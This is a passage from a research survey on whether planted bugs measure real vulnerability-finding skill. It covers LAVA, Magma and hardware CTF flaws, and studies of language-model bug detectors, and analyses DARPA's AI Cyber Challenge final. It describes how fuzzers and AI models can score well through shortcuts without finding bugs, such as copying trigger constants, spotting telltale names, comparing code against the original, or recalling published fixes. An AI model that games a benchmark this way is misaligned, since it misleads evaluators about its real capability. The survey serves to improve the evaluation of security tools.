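| Correct designs wrongly rejected | 22% | 21% |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutations, and ten of the twelve did worse on real bugs. They rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both tests, so a greater tendency to reject code in one test does not explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that a mutation stands out because it changes one visible detail, whereas a real bug is part of code that its writer meant to look right.

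Mahmud's statistical test gives p < 0.001, but it treats the 504 judgments as independent. They come from only 42 designs, and several models may have missed the same difficult bug, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The difference in accuracy was not significant for any single model after correcting for the number of tests. The result does not depend on the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, which missed nine real bugs and four mutations. Without it, the totals are 19 and 5 out of 462.

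The miss rate also depended on the kind of mutation. In a slightly larger set of 50 designs, the models missed 5% of the mutations that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, which is close to the rate for real bugs. They missed only 0.8% of mutations of the other five kinds combined. So some simple mutations may be about as hard to spot as real bugs, and the average miss rate for planted bugs depends on how many of each kind the testers include.

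The "real" bugs in this study's 42 designs are accidental errors that Qwen2.5-Coder language models made when asked to write the designs. Errors made by human developers might be easier or harder to spot.

The bugs are also not vulnerabilities. Each one makes a circuit fail an ordinary test of its specification, while code with a vulnerability usually passes such tests and goes wrong only when an attacker does something unusual. The models had a specification to check the code against, and the designs were only 6 to 134 lines long. Someone looking for a zero-day may have to search millions of lines without an exact description of what the program should do. The study is therefore evidence about how visible a bug is in a short piece of code, but not about how far it is from the main path or how hard it is to trigger.

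Mahmud also found that mistakes in the ground truth can make real bugs look harder to find than they are. Six further designs had correct logic and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to have missed.

### Other comparisons with AI models

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) found a much larger difference in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a study of code review in which five models looked for bugs in changes to a program. They scored each model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of the model's reports that are correct. The best model scored 0.847 on 100 planted bugs but 0.066 on 50 real bug fixes from well-known open source projects.

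These figures are weak evidence on whether the bugs themselves differ. The planted changes had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. No planted change was longer than 40 lines, and real changes needed at least 20 to be included, so the two groups hardly overlap in size. Kumar and colleagues call size the main predictor of the scores. They also generated the answer key for the real changes automatically, treating every passage that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Real fixes often include reformatting and other cleanup, so a model could lose points for not reporting bugs in harmless lines.

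Garg and Degiovanni (2025) asked 14 models to repair 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 planted ones that imitate them. The models repaired the real ones more often. One possible reason is that they remembered the public fixes.

The uneven number of imitations could also produce this result. Four of the 15 real vulnerabilities account for 28 of the 41 imitations. Suppose a model fails on those four and all their imitations but succeeds on everything else. It then repairs 11 of the 15 real vulnerabilities (73%) but only 13 of the 41 artificial ones (32%), even though each imitation is exactly as hard as its original. The models were old by current standards, with GPT-4o among the newest, and they only had to repair a function already identified as vulnerable. Finding that function may be much harder.

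### Attempts to make planted bugs harder

Bundt and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using planted bugs because they are easy to produce in large numbers. They recommended triggers that depend on values the program computes from several separate parts of the input, as the triggers of organic bugs often do. They also wanted bugs placed farther from the main path, which is harder because LAVA can guarantee a trigger only along a known path.

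A tester could use symbolic execution to find inputs that reach hard-to-reach code and then plant bugs there. But all the planted bugs would be in places that symbolic execution can reach, so tools that use the same technique would have an advantage.

*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* recommended making planted bugs more realistic by using more varied values to match, transformations of the input, triggers that depend on the program's state, and more types of vulnerability. Its experiment with base64 tested only the first two, which together made the bugs easier for AFL to find. Realism and difficulty are therefore separate goals, and increasing one can reduce the other.

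FixReverter can put bugs wherever it finds a suitable safety check to delete. The fuzzers that Zhang and colleagues tested never reached most of its bugs, so many were probably far from the main path or impossible to reach. Of the 219 bugs that caused a crash on their own, 19% were triggered by only one fuzzer. This makes the bugs useful for telling fuzzers apart, but it does not show that they are as hard to find as organic bugs.

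In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid testing language models on overly simple bugs. They had a model write each bug as a change to a correct Python program, which produced 12,629 buggy programs. All 13 models they tested were worse at repairing these bugs than the bugs in existing benchmarks. Here too, the comparison was with other test bugs, and the task was repair.

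None of these studies shows that its planted bugs match organic ones in difficulty. To show that, researchers would have to run several tools on both kinds of bug in the same programs, with the same options and sanitizers. Similar average recall would not be enough, because tools can miss the two kinds for different reasons. If a fuzzer misses half of the planted bugs because of rare trigger values and half of the organic bugs because it never reaches the code, getting better at guessing values would raise its score on the planted bugs without helping it find organic ones.

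## Can a tool find planted bugs by recognising how they were made?

Planted bugs that all come from one process share features that organic bugs may lack, and a tool that exploits those features gets a high score without getting better at discovery. Planting the bugs farther from the main path does not solve this. Suppose a tester hides 1,000 bugs deep in a program, and each takes effect only when four bytes of the input match a constant stored in the program. A tool that learns to copy constants into its inputs can satisfy all 1,000 triggers, so the bugs test much less than their number suggests.

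### Copying the answer out of the program

Most LAVA bugs have this kind of trigger. Bundt and colleagues extracted the constants from each compiled program and gave them to the fuzzer AFL as a dictionary. In 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without the dictionary and 655 with it.

The dictionary helps so much because it leaves the fuzzer far fewer inputs to try. As a rough example, suppose the input file is 1,000 bytes long and the dictionary has 1,000 constants. There are about a million ways to write one of the constants somewhere in the file, and a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs per second can test them all in about 17 minutes. Trying every four-byte value in every position would take about 136 years.

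Using a dictionary is fair. AFL has supported dictionaries since 2015, and they also help find organic bugs, since many file formats contain fixed markers. But AFL gained this much only because so many of the planted bugs had the same kind of trigger, while the triggers of real vulnerabilities are much more varied.

The dictionary can also change which fuzzer looks best. Bundt and colleagues describe AFL and its relatives as mostly useless on LAVA's bugs without such help, yet most fuzzing papers don't report whether the fuzzers had a dictionary. Splitting comparisons, so that the fuzzer can match a constant one byte at a time, has a similar effect.

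LAVA's three-value triggers were supposed to make copying useless. The tcpdump bug that took AFL about three days has the trigger

x × y − z = 0xe2d6e451

where x, y and z are four-byte values from the input. The intended solution uses three values made up of printable characters, but several fuzzers found much simpler ones. If x is 1 and z is 0, the equation becomes y = 0xe2d6e451. That constant was in AFL's dictionary, which is probably how AFL found the bug. If x and y are both 0, z has to be −0xe2d6e451, which is 0x1d291baf in four-byte arithmetic. A solver can compute this immediately.

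The same trick works to different degrees on the three equations that LAVA uses, where C is the constant stored in the program:

| Trigger | Simple choice | What remains | Is copying C enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = C × (x + y) | x = 1, y = 0 | z = C | Yes |
| x × y = z + C | x = 1, z = 0 | y = C | Yes |
| C = (x + 2) × (y + 3) × (z + 1) | x = 1, y = 0 | 9 × (z + 1) = C | No, but a solver can compute z |

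Copying doesn't work on the third equation because setting any two of the values to 0 or 1 never leaves C itself as the answer. The equation still doesn't test whether a tool can handle three unknowns at once.

### Many copies of one bug

AI systems trained on planted bugs can learn to detect those bugs without learning to detect real ones reliably. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors trained on correct programs to which researchers had added artificial errors. The detectors could be over 90% accurate on other artificial errors, but when they scanned real software, fewer than 10% of their reports were correct. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between planted and real bugs, and found that a second round of training on real bugs helped a lot.

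Part of the drop may come from how rare real bugs are. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of buggy functions and 90% of bug-free ones, and scans 1,000 functions, ten of which are buggy. It finds nine of the bugs but also raises 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of its reports are correct. This would happen even if real bugs were no harder to detect than planted ones.

Flaws written by a language model can be as repetitive as LAVA's. *CWEEP* (2026) introduces a tool that searches chip designs for suspicious patterns. One test used BugWhisperer, a collection of 3,874 small hardware designs in which a language model had planted flaws. The tool gave 52 warnings in three categories of flaw that the model was not meant to plant. The flagged designs reused the same few templates with almost no variation, and the paper concludes that "there is only one unique bug." A tool that recognizes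 this bug could get credit for dozens of finds. The rest of the collection may be more varied, since a pattern checker tends to flag similar code.

### Odd names and style

Fuzzers mostly exploit how a program behaves when it runs. An AI system that reads the code could use other shortcuts, such as spotting unusual names or style, checking what changed recently, or recalling the original program or a published fix.

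In LAVA's standard mode, a text search for `lava_get` lists the places where the planted bugs take effect. Bundt and colleagues warn more generally that automatically generated names, and data flows that don't fit the rest of the program, let toolmakers optimize for the test. Korda and Evron (2026) make a similar point in *OpenAnt* about Juliet, a widely used collection of over 80,000 artificial test cases. Its file names include the type of flaw, as in "CWE89_SQL_Injection", so a model can give the right answer without analyzing the code.

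These are arguments about what a tool could do. To measure the effect, a tester would have to run the same tool on the same bugs with and without the telltale names.

Pushkar and colleagues tried to avoid such traces by telling Qwen2.5-32B, the model that planted their flaws, to make subtle changes and leave no comments or clues. It was also one of the five models they tested on finding the flaws. On files with one flaw, it had the lowest recall of the five in all four programming languages. In C, it found 70% of the flaws, while the others found 90% to 95%. This is some evidence against the idea that a model can recognize flaws it planted itself, although Qwen2.5-32B may just be worse at the task.

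I find another of their results more suspicious. In the C files, over 99% of the flaw types each model named were ones the testers had asked for. The files were long and came from real projects, so the models had many chances to name a wrong type. The planted flaws may have stood out from the surrounding code, but a scoring error could also produce such figures.

### Comparing the program with its original

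If a tester plants a flaw as the latest change in a program's version history, an AI agent with access to the history can find it by reading only that change. Some tasks in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge supplied the change on purpose, but in other tests the history can reveal it by accident. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a vulnerability is exploitable, therefore deletes the history and provides only a snapshot of the code. This precaution does not measure how much agents gain from reading the history.

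Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AttackonCTF*, measured how well language models do when they have the original for comparison. They used 50 vulnerabilities that experts had planted in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, for hardware hacking competitions in 2025. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in four set-ups:

- The model saw only the differences between the buggy and the original design.
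- The model saw the full buggy code, and a search system retrieved related passages from the original.
- The search system also retrieved past changes to the design and discussions of them.
- The search system retrieved passages from the original and entries from the CWE catalogue of weaknesses.

The models found 83.3% of the bugs when they saw only the differences, and 75.0% to 77.1% in the other set-ups. Adding past changes to the search raised detection only from 75.0% to 77.1%. This doesn't show that version history is harmless, because the past changes were made to the original design and did not include the planting of the bugs.

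Rostami and colleagues then obfuscated the designs. A language model renamed signals, rewrote logic in equivalent forms and added harmless changes, and a checking tool verified that the circuits still behaved the same. They repeated the test for two of the set-ups:

| | Planted bugs found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Differences only, before obfuscation | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| Differences only, after full obfuscation | 54.3% | 15.5% |
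| Original and CWE entries, before obfuscation | 77.1% | 69.2% |
| Original and CWE entries, after full obfuscation | 48.9% | 15.3% |

If each correct report was about a different bug, the models in the first set-up raised about 150 false alarms per 50 planted bugs, up from about 20, which is a larger increase than the percentages may suggest. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly comparing the two designs, because changes that preserve the circuit's behavior should have little effect on a model that truly analyzed the circuit.

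The false alarms fit this explanation, but the experiment lacks an important control. All four set-ups gave the model access to the original, so we don't know how many bugs the models would have found by reading the buggy design alone, or how much the obfuscation would have reduced that number. Rewritten code can be harder to understand even for a careful reader who has never seen the original.

A model might be able to make the same comparison from memory, since its training data probably includes popular open source programs. It could then find even a brand-new flaw by detecting that a familiar function has changed. Rostami and colleagues supplied the original, so their results don't show whether models can do this. *MASFuzzer* (2026) raises a related concern about a tool that uses a language model to write harnesses. Good harnesses for popular libraries are already public, so the model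 may be reproducing them from its training data. The paper concedes that this is largely unavoidable in comparisons with traditional tools, and it doesn't measure the effect either.

### Remembering the published fix

A model can also find a reinserted bug by using a memorised fix. For example, a model that has memorised the fix for libpng's division bug can report that Magma's copy lacks the two type conversions, without working out that the calculation can overflow.

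Researchers have measured this kind of memory on public vulnerabilities in the original versions of the software, not on bugs reinserted into newer code. Yang and colleagues found that agents succeeded about twice as often when they could identify the software. What the agents wrote as they worked showed that they drew on prior knowledge of the software in 31.3% of attempts where it was identifiable, and specifically brought up known or suspected vulnerabilities in 24.2%. For Copyparty, a file server, they succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts when it was anonymous and in all 12 when it was identifiable.

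Memory can also mislead a model. When the software was identifiable as Gitea, a code-hosting program, the model Kimi K2.6 pursued old vulnerabilities unrelated to the one in the test. Some other attempts succeeded when the software was anonymous and failed when it was identifiable. A low score on a famous bug therefore doesn't prove that a model has no memory of the program.

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) describes a tool that follows a Python program step by step and uses a language model to work out how each operation changes the data. The tool did about as well on vulnerabilities reported after the model's training cutoff as on older ones, so there was no sign that remembering published vulnerabilities helped it. Narrow questions about single operations probably give a model less opportunity to recall a published vulnerability than a request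 to search the whole program.

Magma's bugs are especially exposed. According to Hazimeh and colleagues, at least 45 papers had used Magma by September 2025, and users had made 108 copies of its public repository, which includes the edits that put the bugs back. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) tested language models on Magma's bugs, using the source code and also code reconstructed from the compiled program, which imitates software whose source is secret. Comparing the two might help show whether the models had memorised the bugs, because reconstruction loses comments and many names, but it also makes the code harder to read.

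A tool can benefit from public information about Magma's bugs even if its model has memorised none of it. *SeedAIchemy* (2025) has a language model write search queries to find starting files for a fuzzer, and evaluates the result on Magma. If the search covers public bug reports, it could return the files that trigger the bugs. No one seems to have published a test of how much language models have memorised about Magma. Such a test could compare results on Magma's bugs with results on new, unpublished bugs of the same types in the same programs.

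### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | Shortcut it makes harder | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| More varied triggers | Copying constants | Each new kind of trigger is another pattern to learn |
| Deleting the version history | Looking up the latest change | Removes information that real auditors use |
| Renaming and rewriting the surrounding code | Recognizing the program, its style or a known fix | Takes work and can make honest analysis harder |
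| Harmless decoy edits | Comparing the program with its original | Many more false alarms |
| Fresh, private flaws | Remembering a published fix | Testers need new ones after each publication |

Varied triggers are most useful when testers vary them on purpose and record which trigger each bug has. In *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2019) generated programs in which they controlled four things: the data flow that triggers the bug, the number of constants an input must match, the number of checksums, and the number of possible paths. AFLFast explored paths faster than AFL but, in some programs, missed bugs that AFL found. Because they knew the obstacles in each program, they could trace the missed bugs to a state in which AFLFast stopped producing new inputs, and they fixed the problem. However, their programs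 keep only the structure of real ones. Varied triggers also aren't necessarily hard to satisfy. One of their example checksums accepts any seven numbers whose sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8, so about one in eight random sets would pass.

To hide a program's identity, Yang and colleagues searched its source code for revealing details, then used the program to look for more in its pages and responses. After replacing these details, they checked that the known attack still worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one. They acknowledge that some clues may remain. Their method may also hide too much, since someone looking for zero-days normally knows which program they are examining. In one attempt on Copyparty, which was identifiable, the model recalled a feature specific to that product. Using that knowledge would also be fair in a real search, so results on anonymous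 software may understate what a tool can find in practice.

In Rostami and colleagues' study, decoy edits cut the share of correct reports roughly in half even at the lowest level of obfuscation, 10%. But their method rewrites vulnerable regions of the design, so the edits could still reveal roughly where the flaws are. Spreading decoys over the whole program would avoid this. The resulting false alarms can also help a tester, because a tool that reports harmless edits about as often as planted flaws is probably detecting edits rather than vulnerabilities.

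Decoys and rewrites are also riskier in software than in hardware, because a careless one can create another bug. Rostami and colleagues could use a tool that proves two circuits equivalent, but no tool can prove equivalence for all programs, so software testers often have to rely on ordinary tests.

A model can't have memorised the fix for a newly planted bug, but it may have memorised the host program. Using an unpublished host program would solve this too, but would mean giving up the popular open source programs that make planted bugs realistic. Another common precaution is to use only vulnerabilities published after a model's training cutoff, but *SWE-Test* points out that this delays the problem rather than solving it, because later models will have later cutoffs.

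In its main tasks, *SWE-Test* gives an agent a real program and requires an input that makes the program take a particular branch. This avoids published answers because the agent isn't looking for a vulnerability. Each task is known to be possible because a fuzzer has already found such an input, which is kept hidden. The best of 15 combinations of model and agent software solved 55% of the 60 tasks when it could check how close its attempts came. These tasks test only whether an agent can reach a given place in the code, but finding a zero-day also requires noticing that something there is wrong.

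## What did the planted flaws in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge measure?

The flaws planted for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge measured how reliably the AI systems ran about as much as how well they found bugs. An ordinary fuzzer can trigger more than half of the flaws, and several competing systems broke down during the final. The best evidence about discovery comes from the 22 flaws that the competitors found and the fuzzer missed, although 15 of those were in tasks that showed the systems which code was new.

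### Seven systems and 48 tasks

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and succeeded the Cyber Grand Challenge. Teams built systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities in open source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. The final's scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and DARPA announced the results in August.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), many of whom had competed in the contest or helped organize it, analyzed the final in *SoK* using the systems' source code, the organizers' database and discussions with every team.

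The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, a system could receive up to eight tasks at once. It had no internet access except to approved language models and whatever it needed to build the software.

The 48 scored tasks came from 24 real projects, 14 in C and ten in Java. The smallest, the image library libexif, has 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, has 4.9 million. There were two kinds of task:

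| | Whole codebase | Single change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 16 | 32 |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Known flaws | 33 | 30 |
| What the system received | The program's source code | The source code and a proposed change to it |

In a change-based task, a flaw counted only if the change introduced or exposed it. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of a change to a program's settings that switches on old, vulnerable code that no input could reach before.

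### How the organizers made the flaws

The 63 flaws cover 34 CWE types, with 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old public vulnerabilities. They did not reintroduce the old vulnerabilities themselves because language models might have seen them in training. A few of the 63 were real zero-days discovered while the organizers were preparing the tasks.

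The organizers also added features to some host programs, and some of the flaws are in those features. At least three flaws look like exercises from a hacking contest. Zhang and colleagues describe them as backdoors labeled with the word "flag", which a programmer could fix by deleting them. A system that reads the code could use such labels as a shortcut.

The rules also banned teams from comparing the contest's code with their own copy of the public version, or looking for signs of who had written a passage. DARPA warned that doing so would probably lead to disqualification. This rule controls what teams build into their systems, but it can't stop a language model from making the comparison from memory.

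In the change-based tasks, the size of the change was another possible clue. The changes that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long. The organizers also included changes without planted flaws so that systems could look for zero-days, and these ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million. Size alone was therefore enough to tell the two groups apart. The teams did not know this beforehand, and nothing suggests that any system used it, but a system trained on the published tasks could learn it.

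### How finds, fixes and mistakes scored

A flaw counted only if some input could crash the program through one of the harnesses supplied with the task. To get credit for finding it, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability rather than just point to the faulty line.

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a fix up to 6. Both lost value over time, according to the same formula:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × time allowed))

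A system that correctly paired a proof with the fix for the same flaw earned a bonus of half their combined value. Suppose a system has 12 hours for a task, submits a proof after six hours and a fix after nine, and then pairs them correctly. The proof earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points, the fix earns 6 × 0.625 = 3.75, and the pairing adds 2.625, for a total of 7.875. Only 19% of those points come directly from finding the flaw.

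Systems could also score points by judging whether outside reports of possible vulnerabilities were correct. They could earn more by matching those reports to proofs and fixes, but they lost points for wrong matches.

To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied each task's score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. The penalty is very mild. A system that is right 90% of the time loses almost nothing, one that is right half the time loses 6%, and one that is right 40% of the time loses 13%. A maintainer who had to check all the wrong submissions would probably consider them more costly than that.

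A fix had to leave the program working and stop every known proof for the flaw, including proofs from other teams. A system could get credit for a fix even if it had no proof of its own. Three systems did this in shadowsocks-libev, a program for getting around internet censorship, by fixing flaws they had never triggered in a large function with five similar overflows. So a system could notice, understand and repair a flaw without getting credit for finding it.

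### What the seven systems found

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68% of all the flaws and 80% of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found genuine zero-days.

The number of flaws was uncertain at first, even though the organizers had planted most of them. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the total as 70, which put recall (the share of flaws found) at 77%. The organizers later reduced the total to 63, which raised recall by nine percentage points although no more flaws had been found.

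In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%). DARPA presents the increase as progress. The systems surely did improve, but the flaws, projects, budgets and rules also changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much of an improvement there was.

The figure of 54 counts every flaw that at least one system found, and no single system came close to that total. The table gives the number of different vulnerabilities, including zero-days, for which each team submitted a correct proof, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' counts of submissions and their accuracy.

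| Team | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct fixes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | Failed on every task from one project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | Little progress after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | Little progress after the fourth phase; many wrong fixes |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | Many wrong fixes |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | Wrong setting for its language model budget |
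| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | Error in the code that submitted fixes |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | Ran out of memory and stopped |

Team Atlanta's recall on the 63 known flaws was at most 68%, a figure that assumes none of its 43 proofs was for a zero-day. The fourth-placed team's recall can be calculated more exactly. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the team's 28 finds were zero-days, so it found 22 of the 63 known flaws, or 35%.

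The ranking is a poor guide to discovery ability. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had nearly as many correct proofs as the winner but came sixth, mainly because an error kept most of its fixes from scoring. Its system relied mainly on traditional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting files. Its results suggest that good fuzzing was enough to find many of the flaws.

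### What an ordinary fuzzer could find

Zhang and colleagues later measured how hard the flaws were to find by running a parallel fuzzer without a language model. A parallel fuzzer is a group of fuzzers that run at once and share their most useful inputs. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness, ran it three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

| | C | Java | Total |
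|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer, found by a competing system | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The fuzzer found 75% of the C flaws but only 17% of the Java flaws. Java inputs often have to follow complicated rules, such as XML's, and the starting files for the Java projects were worse. Many of the Java flaws also make a program hang or use up its memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

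Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that lead to a flaw. This made the test easier for the fuzzer than the contest would have been, because the competitors did not know which harnesses those were. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, so giving each of them 16 cores at once would take 752 cores. But Zhang and colleagues might have found more flaws with a longer run, a different fuzzer or some of the teams' private collections of starting files.

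Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of fixing flaws and got a similar result. They gave two fairly simple AI agents a proof for each of the 63 flaws and asked for a fix. Between them, the agents correctly fixed 36. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied only these standard techniques, but reliably under contest conditions, would have finished in the top three.

The 22 flaws that only the competing systems found are the best evidence that those systems could do more than fuzz. One of them is in Commons Compress, a Java library for unpacking archives. The planted code cleans up the names of files in an archive before decoding them, when it should decode them first. An attacker can therefore write "..", which stands for the parent folder, in an encoded form such as "%2e%2e". The cleanup misses this form, and the library can then write a file outside the intended folder.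 A fuzzer is unlikely to produce such a name through random changes, and it gets little indication that it is getting closer. A language model can read the two steps, see that they are in the wrong order and write the name directly.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models because nearly all teams had added them to their fuzzers and few had made other large improvements. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test any system with its language model switched off.

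The systems' advantage over the baseline fuzzer was largest in change-based tasks, where the code change gave them a hint about where to look. In one curl task, for example, a system could concentrate on 881 changed lines out of about 238,000, while the fuzzer made no use of the change. Of the 22 flaws that the systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 were in change-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues' examples suggest that the five Java flaws nobody found were all in whole-codebase tasks. If so, the systems found 15 of the 17 flaws that the fuzzer missed in change-based tasks, but only 7 of 12 in whole-codebase tasks.

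Developers who review each change before accepting it have the same hint, so the change-based results are relevant to them. Someone looking for a bug that has been in a program since 2010, like the one in FFmpeg, usually has no such hint. The evidence for that kind of search comes from only about seven flaws.

The Java flaws that nobody found show how planted bugs can make each other harder to find. One harness for the PDF library pdfbox could reach six flaws, four that make the program hang and two that exhaust its memory. Once a fuzzer finds the easiest way to make the program hang, it keeps triggering the same hang and makes little further progress. The hangs also look so similar that systems could mistake different flaws for duplicates. A developer would fix the first flaw and continue testing, but none of the competing systems tried this.

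### Flaws that were easy to find on purpose

The organizers did not intend some of the C flaws to be hard to find. They wrote in their notes that the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and the Linux system manager systemd were meant to test fixing and the recognition of duplicates. These three projects contain 21 of the 40 C flaws. If the fuzzer found all 21, it found only nine of the other 19, or 47%. The 75% figure for C therefore partly reflects the organizers' choice of flaws.

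The evidence mostly supports the organizers' account. In the repair test, Zhang and colleagues had experts review the fixes that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Several of the rejected fixes were for flaws in Wireshark. One flaw was easy to trigger but hard to repair, because a correct fix required knowing how a standard for industrial cameras lays out its memory addresses.

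The five flaws in shadowsocks-libev tested whether systems could tell flaws apart. All five are overflows in the same function and differ only in their line numbers, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one flaw. The flaws were easy to repair, since each needed only a length check.

These flaws were useful for the contest, which was about repairing software as well as finding bugs. But they shouldn't count for much in an estimate of how well AI systems discover vulnerabilities, and the headline figure of 86% counts them the same as all the others.

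### Stenberg's review of the curl flaws

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed the contest's five curl tasks in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). He found the flaws "rather straight forward", suspected that many current tools could find them, and thought future contests should use harder ones.

In each of three tasks, the organizers invented a network protocol, added code to curl to handle it, and put a null pointer error in that code. (A null pointer is an address that points to nothing, so a program usually crashes when it tries to use one.) One of the protocols was called "totallyfineprotocl" [sic]. Stenberg noted that the three errors were very similar.

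The other three flaws were more varied. In one, curl copies a line of a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. In another, an invented login method for an old dictionary protocol lets an attacker control the formatting instructions for a debugging message. In the last, the code uses the current second to look up an entry in a table that covers 0 to 59, but a minute with a leap second also has a second 60, which is past the end of the table. A programmer could easily make this mistake.

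The organizers' notes about testing fixes don't explain why the curl flaws were simple, because curl was not one of the three projects they apply to. But the curl flaws were also harder to trigger than Stenberg's description suggests. Zhang and colleagues list the same six flaws, and their types and distribution over the tasks show which is which:

| Flaw | Obstacle to triggering it | Who found it |
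|---|---|---|
| Null pointer, first invented protocol | The input has to follow a structured format | Competing systems, but not the fuzzer |
| Null pointer, second invented protocol | The code scrambles the data with bit operations | Nobody |
| Null pointer, third invented protocol | AES encryption and Base64 encoding | Nobody |
| Overflow of the 64-byte buffer | The path to the code goes through an indirect function call | Competing systems, but not the fuzzer |
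| Formatting instructions | None described | The fuzzer, a competing system or both |
| Leap second | None described | The fuzzer, a competing system or both |

So the fuzzer missed at least four of the six flaws, and everyone missed two of them. Those two are among the null pointer errors that Stenberg considered crude. His judgment is consistent with this result because he assessed how easy the mistakes are to see in the code, while the contest required an input that triggers them. The website he used showed only part of the code, so he may not have seen the encryption.

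The third protocol shows the difference between spotting a flaw and triggering it. A reader can spot the null pointer error in a few lines. But to trigger it, a system has to work out which data the program needs at that point and find an input that becomes that data after decoding and encryption. An error in any step makes the input useless. Zhang and colleagues think the language models made mistakes in some of these steps, and suggest that systems could use other tools to check each one.

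This was a weakness in calculation more than in finding vulnerabilities. A short program can do AES encryption without errors, and today's AI agents routinely write and run such programs, so they might well succeed where the 2025 systems failed. Sheng and colleagues have used the contest's data to build a public leaderboard for testing newer models, though the tasks and their answers are now public.

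Stenberg had heard that the general plan was to reintroduce old curl vulnerabilities, and he didn't know why the organizers hadn't done so. The likely reason is their concern about training data. Inventing protocols avoided that problem, but it put the flaws in new code that no curl user had run and no maintainer had reviewed.

Stenberg was also puzzled by the fifth task, which listed no vulnerabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, it contained no planted flaw, and its change of over 51,000 lines was included only so that systems could search it for zero-days.

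He cautioned that he had hardly looked at the flaws in other projects, which might have been harder. He also suspected that the real difficulty was the large number of other possible problems the tools would report. Another AI tool had recently produced a list of more than 600 for the curl project.

### When the competing systems broke down

A system may miss a flaw because it can't find it or because it isn't working at the time. The second reason was common in this contest, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the differences in score.

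The most damaging task was probably a Wireshark task in the third phase. Its compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Trail of Bits and Theori had been doing well until then but made little progress after the third and fourth phases. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before its central computer ran out of memory and stopped working.

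Team Atlanta won the competition, but its system did no useful work on the tasks for poi, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, although it appeared to be running. It missed the seven flaws in those tasks, but that doesn't show whether it could have found them. The team also writes in *AIxCC Final and Team Atlanta* that a faulty line of code, which it discovered only hours before the deadline, "nearly destroyed our chances".

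The timing of the tasks made the effect larger. The fuzzer could find most of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, but these flaws came in the third phase or later. A system that broke down early therefore missed many of the easiest flaws, and its results make it look much worse at discovery than it was.

Smaller technical problems also caused systems to miss flaws that they could otherwise have found. The flaw in the video decoder dav1d, for example, is a calculation whose result is too large for the program to store. Most systems relied on a sanitizer that detects memory errors and misses this kind of flaw. Several teams had included a suitable sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. The pdfbox tasks came with their own copy of a Java fuzzer, which replaced the version that teams had installed. All seven systems missed the same two of the 34 flaws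 that the baseline fuzzer found.

Strategy affected the scores too. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty, but lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and finished third.

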